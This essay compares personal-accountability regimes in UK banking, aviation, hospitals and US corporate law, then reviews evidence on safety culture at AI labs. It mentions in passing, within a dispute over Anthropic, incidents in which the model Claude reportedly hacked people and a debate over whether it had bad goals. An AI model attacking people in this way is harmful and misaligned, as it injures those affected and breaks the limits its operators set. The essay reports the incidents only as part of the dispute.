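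The Bank of England's culture score, which starts before the regime did, showed no overall improvement. The score is an imperfect measure, but it suggests the 94% figure may be too favourable.

A better test would use the way the government introduced the regime in stages. Banks joined in March 2016, but most firms that only the FCA regulates, such as asset managers, joined in December 2019. For almost four years, they could have served as a comparison group. Researchers would calculate

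effect = (change at banks) − (change at asset managers)

Suppose upheld complaints fell from 10 to 7 per thousand customers at banks over those years, and from 10 to 8 at asset managers. The regime could then account for a fall of only one complaint per thousand at banks, because complaints fell by two per thousand at asset managers too. This comparison works only if complaints at the two groups would have followed similar trends without the regime, which is doubtful because banks were also adapting to other new rules after the financial crisis. The PRA could not make this comparison in its evaluation because it covered only firms that the PRA itself regulates.

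### What insiders told researchers

For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, the law academics Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Several thought individual accountability had made decision-making more conscientious, and some had seen clearer records of how firms reached decisions. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risks for fear of personal liability. The same requirement can produce both results, because a written record can help managers think through a decision or prepare a defence.

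Hickman and Brener were surprised to find that the regime had little effect on hiring. Some interviewees said that personal accountability could put candidates off, particularly for non-executive roles, but the interviews did not support stories of people demanding "danger money" to take senior jobs. Slow approvals caused more trouble, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries. The PRA had heard similar complaints about recruiting technology specialists, though it partly attributed them to high demand for their skills.

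Interviewees with legal expertise also worried that former employees would sue over negative references. Some firms respond by writing vague ones, which are less useful to the next employer.

Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, add that firms seemed to make an intense effort when the regime started and that regulators' attention later moved elsewhere. This matches the survey results, which rose quickly and then levelled off. All the interviewees appeared to agree that accountability and documentation had improved, but they disagreed about culture. They had all either worked on implementing the regime or felt its effects personally, so they knew it well but also had a stake in it.

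### The Staley cases

The best-known person to face penalties under the new rules is Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters about a senior employee it had recently hired and about Staley's part in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. The team failed, but when a chief executive tries to identify a critic, other people have good reason not to raise concerns.

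In 2018 the FCA and the PRA together fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, and the regulators required the bank to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. The regulators did not find him unfit for his job, and he ran Barclays for another three years.

The second case concerned Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about it, and Staley approved a reply saying that the two men were not close and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank. But he had described Epstein in emails as one of his deepest friends, and they had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in the financial industry.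 He challenged the decision, and in June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

These cases show that regulators will pursue the head of a very large bank and can win when he fights back. They provide less evidence about the SMCR's main innovation, which is to make senior managers answerable for specific parts of a bank, because Staley broke rules about his own conduct and his honesty with regulators. The Abarca case relied much more on the responsibilities that his bank had assigned to him. The second Staley case took almost six years from the misleading letter to the tribunal's decision, which came long after he had left Barclays.

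### Do few penalties mean failure?

Between the start of 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, six of them in the 2019/20 financial year. Sixteen were still open then, and another case was waiting for a tribunal. The cases that had ended in enforcement mostly concerned breaches of the older standards, because investigations take a long time.

Critics see the small number of penalties as a sign of failure. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concluded that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding the regime back. A rough calculation supports the critics. If regulators investigate six people a year among the holders of 7,850 roles, and every investigation ends in a fine the size of Abarca's, the expected cost is

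£81,620 × 6 ÷ 7,850 ≈ £62 per role per year

A saving of £62 is too small to change how a bank executive behaves. If the regime deters people, it must do so through the other consequences of an investigation, such as years of uncertainty, legal bills, publicity and the possible end of a career.

Defenders reply that the regime exists to prevent failures, so a low number of penalties could mean it works. The PRA says it uses the SMCR mainly for supervision and keeps enforcement for significant failures. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed on the question, but overall they thought enforcement mattered mainly as a signal.

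The number of penalties doesn't show whether the regime changed how banks behave, because a rule leads to very few penalties if everyone obeys it or if nobody enforces it. The number of failures is more informative. The regime clearly didn't prevent the failures at Barclays in 2016 or TSB in 2018, but regulators pursued an executive in both cases. Critics would have a stronger case if they could list serious failures since 2016 for which no senior manager had to account, publicly or otherwise.

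Regulators could make such a list easier to compile by publishing what they decided about the responsible manager after each major failure, including when they concluded the manager had taken reasonable steps. Executives would learn what the standard requires, and outsiders could distinguish good conduct from weak enforcement. Regulators could leave out the names of managers they cleared, though colleagues and journalists would often guess them.

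### Australia and Ireland

Other countries have copied the British regime, but their experience does not yet help much in judging it. Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in 2018, starting with the largest banks, and replaced it with a broader Financial Accountability Regime from 2024. Hickman and Brener report some success in shifting culture there, along with familiar complaints about paperwork and fear. The regime's effects are hard to separate from those of Australia's public inquiry into financial misconduct.

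Ireland's version took effect for executives in July 2024. It closely follows the British model but covers all non-executive directors, whereas Britain's covers only those with particular roles. It is too new to have produced much evidence, but its wider scope should eventually show whether personal accountability discourages people from joining boards, as some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees feared.

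### Halving the burden

The British government is now easing the regime. Ministers announced a review in December 2022, and in July 2025 they said that they and the regulators aimed to halve its burden while keeping individual accountability strong. The first changes came in April 2026. Firms now have 12 weeks to apply for approval of an unexpected replacement, instead of 12 weeks to obtain it, and simpler rules on overlapping roles will cut the number of certification roles by around 15%, according to the FCA (2026).

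The larger changes need a new law. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would remove the certification regime from statute and let the regulators write a lighter replacement in their own rulebooks. It would also let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval, and repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities. The regulators could still require these statements under their own rules, and could change the requirements without going back to Parliament.

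A significant majority of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation supported taking certification out of the law, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought it reinforced accountability below the top tier. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 89% of firms said the certification regime covered the right people and 10% said it covered too many. The questions were different, and consultations attract people who want change. Even so, firms that had told their regulator they were content with the regime's scope were less attached to it when the government offered to remove it.

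The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains the changes, had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It reached the House of Commons in September and was at committee stage there in late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

The regulators published their detailed proposals in October, before the bill had passed. EconoTimes reports that firms would still have to check that staff were competent and suitable, but would no longer have to certify them. For most staff below senior manager level, firms would report disciplinary cases only if they ended in a final written warning or dismissal. Senior managers would still have the duty of responsibility, even if their appointment no longer needed approval. Lawyers have warned that relying on notification could let in "bad apples", according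 to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

The FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. It estimates a net benefit of £1.91 billion over ten years, after one-off costs of £61.7 million. At the 3.5% discount rate that the Treasury recommends for public policy, ten years of those savings are worth about £1.98 billion, or £1.92 billion after the one-off costs. This nearly matches the FCA's total, so its estimate seems to include almost nothing for the cost of any extra misconduct. Yet the FCA accepts that the changes could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

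The omission is understandable, because nobody has measured how much misconduct the SMCR prevents. Firms can add up the hours they spend on certificates, but the scandals that the regime may have prevented are hard to count. For this reason, a cost-benefit analysis of almost any preventive rule will tend to favour cutting it. The reforms will also make the benefits harder to measure, since firms will report fewer disciplinary cases.

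The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and hope to bring the changes into force in the second half of that year. If they apply the changes to some types of firm first, they will have another chance to create a comparison group, which was never used under the original regime.

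## Does personal liability make people hide problems?

Some managers in British banks have become more defensive since the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) made them personally answerable. Hiding problems would be worse than defensiveness, because the person who knows most about a fault is often the one who caused it.

Suppose an engineer makes a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Admitting it costs a month's pay. Covering it up costs four months' pay if someone finds out, but the chance of that is only 10%, so staying silent costs 0.4 months' pay on average. If both penalties doubled, silence would still cost less, at an average of 0.8 months' pay compared with two months' pay for admitting the mistake. A regulator can change the engineer's choice by catching far more mistakes or by waiving the penalty for people who come forward. Aviation regulators have mostly waived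 the penalty.

### Just culture

Aviation safety experts call their approach a just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which staff willingly report safety problems but know which conduct is unacceptable. It replaced the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s, which had no way to deal with people who repeatedly and deliberately took dangerous risks. Reason wrote in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by airlines, regulators and unions, that aviation organisations which had tried to separate culpable unsafe acts from blameless ones judged only about 10% culpable.

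The guide distinguishes four kinds of conduct. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab releases a model without a required safety test. Forgetting the test is human error. Failing to realise that the model needed it, when a competent engineer would have, is negligence. Knowing that the test mattered and skipping it to meet a deadline is recklessness, and sabotaging the test is an intentional violation. Under the guide's version of a just culture, companies discipline people for recklessness and intentional violations but not for error or negligence. Investigators can also ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in those circumstances. If so, blaming the individual achieves little, and the company should change the circumstances.

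Negligence is the hardest case. The guide quotes the American Law Institute's argument that the threat of punishment gives people a reason to take care and draw on their experience. It also quotes two legal scholars who reply that someone unaware of a risk arguably doesn't deserve blame and can't be deterred.

The SMCR's "reasonable steps" standard does punish negligence. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca over the TSB migration without finding him reckless, so he probably would not have been punished under the aviation guide. It makes sense to treat executives and air traffic controllers differently. A controller who misreads a screen has seconds to notice, and no threat will prevent the slip. Abarca had twelve days between receiving his supplier's letter and signing his own statement, and fear of a fine could have prompted him to ask for an update.

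Staff also have to believe that the authorities will be lenient. New Zealand's aviation regulator decided to take legal action only over recklessness, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this made many people think twice before reporting.

### Counting errors in hospitals

Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Her study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

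The recorded error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and it was higher in the better-led units. Its rank correlation with how well the nurse manager coached staff was 0.74. Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes, and three further findings support this:

- Errors that investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them correlated with coaching at 0.79. For errors that also showed up in patients' charts, the figure was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance.
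- Harm from drugs that involved no human error had no link with leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units simply had sicker patients.
- A second researcher, who had not seen the data, observed each unit and ranked them all on openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

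The study covered only eight units, and answers to the most direct question, on whether a mistake "is held against you", were not significantly linked to the error rate. Edmondson also accepted that nobody could separate the errors people made from those they detected, so the study doesn't show that the open units were safer. The results do illustrate the danger of judging safety by error counts. A regulator who compared these units on their recorded errors would have rated one about ten times as safe as another, and might have fined the best-led units for being open about their mistakes.

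### Changing the law on aviation reports

Denmark provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1997 its aviation regulator had to disclose the contents of safety reports under freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

Denmark's parliament changed the law on reporting aviation safety incidents in 2001, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the terms. Pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics must report safety incidents, and the authorities can fine them if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. An employer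 can still retrain someone or take them off a job if safety requires it, but not as a punishment.

The Global Aviation Information Network's guide records 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

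The rise in controllers' reports is less dramatic than it looks, because nearly all the new reports concerned something other than aircraft getting too close to each other. Reports of that kind roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. At the same time, Denmark also made reporting compulsory and told each profession what to report, and the air traffic service set up a new investigation department, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from immunity alone.

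A Dutch case comes closer to isolating the effect of prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported in Flight International that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, which wanted legal protection for controllers. Houtman also linked tougher use of the criminal law to less willingness to report in parts of Dutch aviation (*What is the Relationship between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, 2009). His evidence came mostly from interviews, and he had moved from the aviation police to the air traffic service.

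More reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Danish analysts found that most runway incursions by private pilots, in which an aircraft strays onto a runway, happened at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. After a safety campaign, recorded incursions rose to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 2002 figure, so the fall probably reflects better flying rather than less willingness to report.

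Fear can also make the reports that people do file less truthful. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed a safety-critical organisation of 1,400 people for two years as it began sending incident reports to a confidential safety team instead of line managers. Under the old system, staff readily admitted a simple error, took a reprimand and avoided further questions. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," one employee said, adding that the line manager had encouraged this. After the change, staff sent in more reports, and investigators found deeper causes. Staff said they reported more mainly because they could now make a difference, and that the lack of punishment mattered less. This fits the FSCB's finding that as many bank staff expected the firm to ignore their concerns as feared the consequences of raising them.

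### Executives who certify the accounts

Pilots and nurses are front-line staff, not executives. The United States has more experience of holding executives liable for what their companies disclose. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that its filings contain no material misstatements. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the board's audit committee about any significant weaknesses.

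Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seems to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused this is weak. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Executives may have moved to a method that was harder to call a misstatement. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, confirmed many of these conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices in the analysis.

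Critics also feared that liability would make executives too cautious. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* that several measures of risk-taking fell at American companies compared with foreign ones. Litvak objects in *Defensive Management* that the Act covered every listed company in the country, so a test based on American companies can't rule out other causes. Pryshchepa found in *Disciplining entrenched managers through corporate governance reform* that companies with entrenched managers made more risky investments after the Act, and that these investments added value. Coates and Srinivasan judged the research on lost risk-taking inconclusive. All of these studies concern the Act as a whole, so they are weak evidence about the effect of certification alone.

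Authorities rarely punish executives for false certificates. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought fewer than two dozen such civil actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The agency brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2024 alone. The rule covers negligence, but in over 20 years the agency has never brought a case based only on a negligent certificate. Most of the executives it pursued ran small companies, and it usually added the charge to a fraud case.

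Knowingly signing a false certificate is also a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the signer acted wilfully. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial on this charge, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* quotes a lawyer who said the government had wrongly assumed the case was a "slam-dunk".

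### Executives responsible for food and drugs

American courts can convict executives of food and drug offences they knew nothing about. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national food chain, over rodents in a company warehouse. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive is guilty if they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. The main defence is that prevention was objectively impossible.

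Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, found only 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine since 2000, at six companies. All 13 ended in guilty pleas or convictions, and in ten the government alleged that the executive was personally involved. Daval and colleagues want prosecutors to use the doctrine more, but Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), in *No Walk in the Park*, disagree. Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, want the Justice Department to publish standards for these cases and to give executives notice and a chance to appeal internally before charging them.

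Strict liability should discourage executives from avoiding bad news, because ignorance is no defence. But prosecutors have mostly charged executives who allegedly knew something, so avoiding bad news can still protect them. For example, two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after contaminated eggs made thousands of people ill. The appeals court upheld the sentences partly because the DeCosters had ignored earlier positive tests for salmonella.

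The government alleged that Mark Hermelin, chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical, discovered that the company had made oversized morphine tablets, told employees to minimise written communication about the problem and tried to take over the role of his quality control team. Critics of liability would predict this behaviour, but he also had commercial reasons to keep the fault quiet, so the case can't show that liability caused the secrecy.

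### Can the two rules coexist?

A regulator can both punish executives and protect people who report problems if the two rules apply to different people. *Just culture*, guidance from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, explains that European aviation rules protect employees who report an incident from their employers, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A regulator can still ask why managers ignored the reports.

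Executive liability can even help people who report problems. A "reasonable steps" standard gives executives a reason to want to hear about them, since ignorance is not always an excuse. The best designs make concealment the offence. Denmark fines air traffic controllers for failing to report incidents and gives them immunity when they do. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly makes executives certify that they have told the audit committee about weaknesses in financial controls.

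However, executives control the conditions in which their staff speak up. A manager who could lose their career over a serious fault has more reason to accept a junior employee's quick confession of "human error", as the line managers in Dekker and Laursen's study did. Jes Staley went further and tried to identify the author of a letter about Barclays. Staff therefore need a way to report problems that bypasses anyone who could be penalised for them, and staff at AI labs may also need whistleblower laws.

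The conflict over evidence is harder to resolve. Danish law allows the authorities to use safety reports only for analysis. A regulator bound by the same rule could learn from a report that an executive had ignored a danger, but would need other evidence to act against them. If the regulator could use the reports as evidence, executives would have a reason to discourage reporting. I would keep the Danish restriction, since a regulator with legal powers can demand emails and board minutes but can't make frightened people volunteer what they know.

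### Safety officers

Chief safety and compliance officers are the difficult case, because they are executives who also have to report problems. In British banks, the heads of risk and compliance are senior managers under the SMCR. They depend on staff to bring them problems, and their job is to report those problems to the board.

Personal liability encourages safety officers to record other people's failures but gives them a reason to hide their own. If the head of safety at an AI lab thinks a model needs more testing, liability encourages them to warn the board in writing, because a written warning is their best defence if the board releases the model anyway. But if they discover that their own team missed a dangerous capability in a model already on sale, they could be fined for the poor testing under a reasonable steps standard. Under Danish aviation law, a controller who reported a comparable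 mistake within 72 hours would normally be immune.

There is little direct evidence on how such officers behave. Bentivoglio and colleagues describe the conviction of Gary Osborn, the pharmacist-in-charge of a pharmacy whose wrongly dosed painkillers caused three deaths. Prosecutors alleged only that he was responsible for the pharmacy's procedures, equipment and training. He received probation and a $100,000 fine. But Osborn also owned the company and was its president, so his case is weak evidence about an employee who has to argue with a chief executive.

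The Park test is a sensible way to divide blame because it requires authority as well as responsibility. An executive who can stop a release should answer for it. A safety officer who can only advise should answer for giving honest and complete advice, and one who has a veto should also answer for how they use it. At KV Pharmaceutical, it would have been perverse to punish the head of quality control for the chief executive's interference.

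For an officer's own mistakes, the aviation rule seems better than the banking one. Under the aviation rule, an officer who promptly reports a mistake is not fined unless it was reckless. This would sometimes spare an officer who had done the job badly, but the company could still remove that person, as Danish employers can when a controller's report reveals a lack of competence.

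## What is known about the culture inside AI labs?

People outside AI labs have much less evidence about the labs' culture than bank regulators have about banks' culture. They have the labs' written promises, ratings by nonprofits, accounts from staff who leave or speak out, and a few reviews by evaluators whom one lab let in. None of these measures safety culture directly, but outsiders can use each to answer some questions about it.

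| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published commitments | What a lab has promised | The lab may not do it |
| Outside ratings | How labs compare on practices that outsiders can see | Labs choose most of what outsiders see |
| Testimony | Particular events and documents | The people who speak are not typical |
| Checks with inside access | Whether a lab's public account matches its records | The lab chooses whom to admit and can withhold evidence |

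### What the labs promise

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got the same score for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. These are reasonable promises, but they have little to do with whether a lab would delay a launch for safety.

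Scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90% because both promise staff an anonymous way to report breaches of their frameworks. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid someone to criticise the company) in ways that could stop people raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI got 75%. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise not to retaliate. Nearly all the rest got 10% or less.

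All these scores grade companies' documents, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with many. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Revisions can be more informative because they show what a company has stopped promising. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might let them read unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear reason, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned something or lost interest. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped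 its promise to pause development unilaterally. A company may also weaken its framework on legal advice without changing what it does, especially now that California can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks.

### How outsiders rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, gathered evidence up to June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. The governance grade is based on four indicators: the company's legal structure, how open its whistleblowing policy is, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

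| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance, 2026 | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | 0.5 | No |
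| xAI | D | F | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | 0.5 | No |

Some of these changes are small. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that earns a C+, but the institute's text still gives it a C+. xAI's fall came in the first edition for which the company did not return the questionnaire, so the fall may partly reflect missing information.

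The institute gave a whistleblowing policy zero on any feature it had no information about, so a low score may mean that the policy is bad or that the company has kept it secret. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. None of the nine companies scored any points for checking whether the person who complained has suffered retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring whether its reporting system works.

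OpenAI and Google scored full marks for giving staff a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic and Meta scored zero, although Anthropic's framework promises a way to take complaints about one executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, to the board.

The two ratings sometimes disagree sharply about the same company. OpenAI did badly on speaking up in the study of frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute read OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns and gave it 10 out of 10 for provisions against retaliation. xAI did well in the study of frameworks because it had made a promise, but very badly in the rating by the Institute, which looked for details of a working system. A regulator who used either rating alone could easily rank the two companies in the wrong order.

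The graders found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, at the other end of the table, have no reported cases of retaliation. This could mean they treat critics well, that nobody there dares to criticise them, or that nobody has reported what happened.

The institute accepts that its method may undervalue safety culture, which companies rarely document. It can't verify what companies tell it, and it isn't a neutral observer. Two of its 37 indicators reward companies for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Neither indicator counts towards the governance grade.

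Ratings based on disclosure can also penalise candour. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to its own use of a new model. It said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The graders reasonably criticised this, but other labs may do the same or worse without saying so. Similarly, Edmondson found the highest recorded error rates in the hospital units that were most open about their mistakes.

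### What people who leave or speak up report

The best-known testimony comes from OpenAI. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The news site Vox then reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. The company released most former employees from the promise.

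In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to tolerate public warnings from staff whose internal complaints had failed. The next month, Anthropic publicly renounced the non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

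Leike's complaint was the opinion of a senior insider whose team had struggled to get computing power, and others at OpenAI may have had good reasons to put that computing power elsewhere. The exit agreement, by contrast, was a document whose existence OpenAI did not dispute. It also makes the silence of people who had left earlier harder to interpret, because they may have been content or may have been protecting shares worth a great deal of money.

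The Future of Life Institute also lists more recent disputes, with the companies' replies where there were any:

- OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as its reason.
- An engineer at Google DeepMind told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions.
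- Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London, said that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct. Google said her redundancy was part of a normal restructuring, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims.
- Meta won an emergency ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.
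- Employees at xAI leaked documents in 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 staff to film their own faces to train its chatbot. By late 2025 neither the company nor Musk had responded.

Few of these disputes concern AI safety, and none concerns the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. They are still relevant because an employee who sees a colleague lose a job over one kind of complaint may keep quiet about another. But Woodall's case shows why a regulator shouldn't count allegations as findings.

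Other staff have spoken publicly without a dispute. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there to let their values govern their actions. The same month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands for AI that could conduct mass domestic surveillance or kill without human oversight.

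### Why critics are not a sample

People who leave a lab or criticise it are not a random sample of its staff, so their number is a poor guide to its culture. Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 people. At the first, 100 employees think the company is reckless, and 6% of them say so in public. At the second, 400 think so, but only 1% of them say so in public, because the rest are afraid of losing their shares. The first lab has six public critics and the second has four, although four times as many people at the second are worried. A lab that recruits people because they care about safety will probably also have more public critics.

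Departures also change the mix of views on a team. Suppose 40 members of a 100-person safety team think their company cuts corners, and 20 of them resign. The share of worried people falls from 40% to 25%, so surveys taken before and after the resignations would show an improvement, even though the company had lost half the people most likely to object to a risky launch.

Praise from current employees is also biased, because they chose to work at the lab, often own shares in it and need its goodwill. Interviews with them are therefore no more representative than essays by people who have left.

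Selection bias matters much less when testimony concerns a particular fact. If a contract contains an unfair clause, it doesn't matter who leaked it, and investigators can check an email or a test result against other records. Disgruntled employees help regulators most by providing verifiable facts, such as the date a safety team asked for more time and the name of the person who refused.

### What safety has cost the labs

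A lab's decisions to give up money or time for safety are better evidence of its culture than its promises. Critics and defenders of Anthropic argued over such decisions in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the exchange between Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Calvin's complaints included the abandoned promise to pause, and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objected to a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where its model Claude had hacked people, and played down the possibility that the model had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei replied that the company had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, built strict filters against biological weapons, refused to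 sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US defence department, all at a cost to its business. He agreed that Anthropic had made some mistakes, but said the changes to its framework were necessary for flexibility.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He accepts that its sacrifices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Comparing the lists can't settle the argument, because each man chose his own examples. A fair test would need every decision in which safety conflicted with revenue or speed, including those that never became public, and only the lab has those records.

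Anthropic has retreated from its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This is fairly strong evidence about priorities across the industry, since it does not depend on anyone's account of life inside a lab. But a lab whose staff care a great deal about safety could still decide that pausing alone would achieve little if it expects its rivals to carry on.

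### An evaluator inside Anthropic

The most revealing check so far concerned one sentence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which said that help from AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic showed a private version to METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

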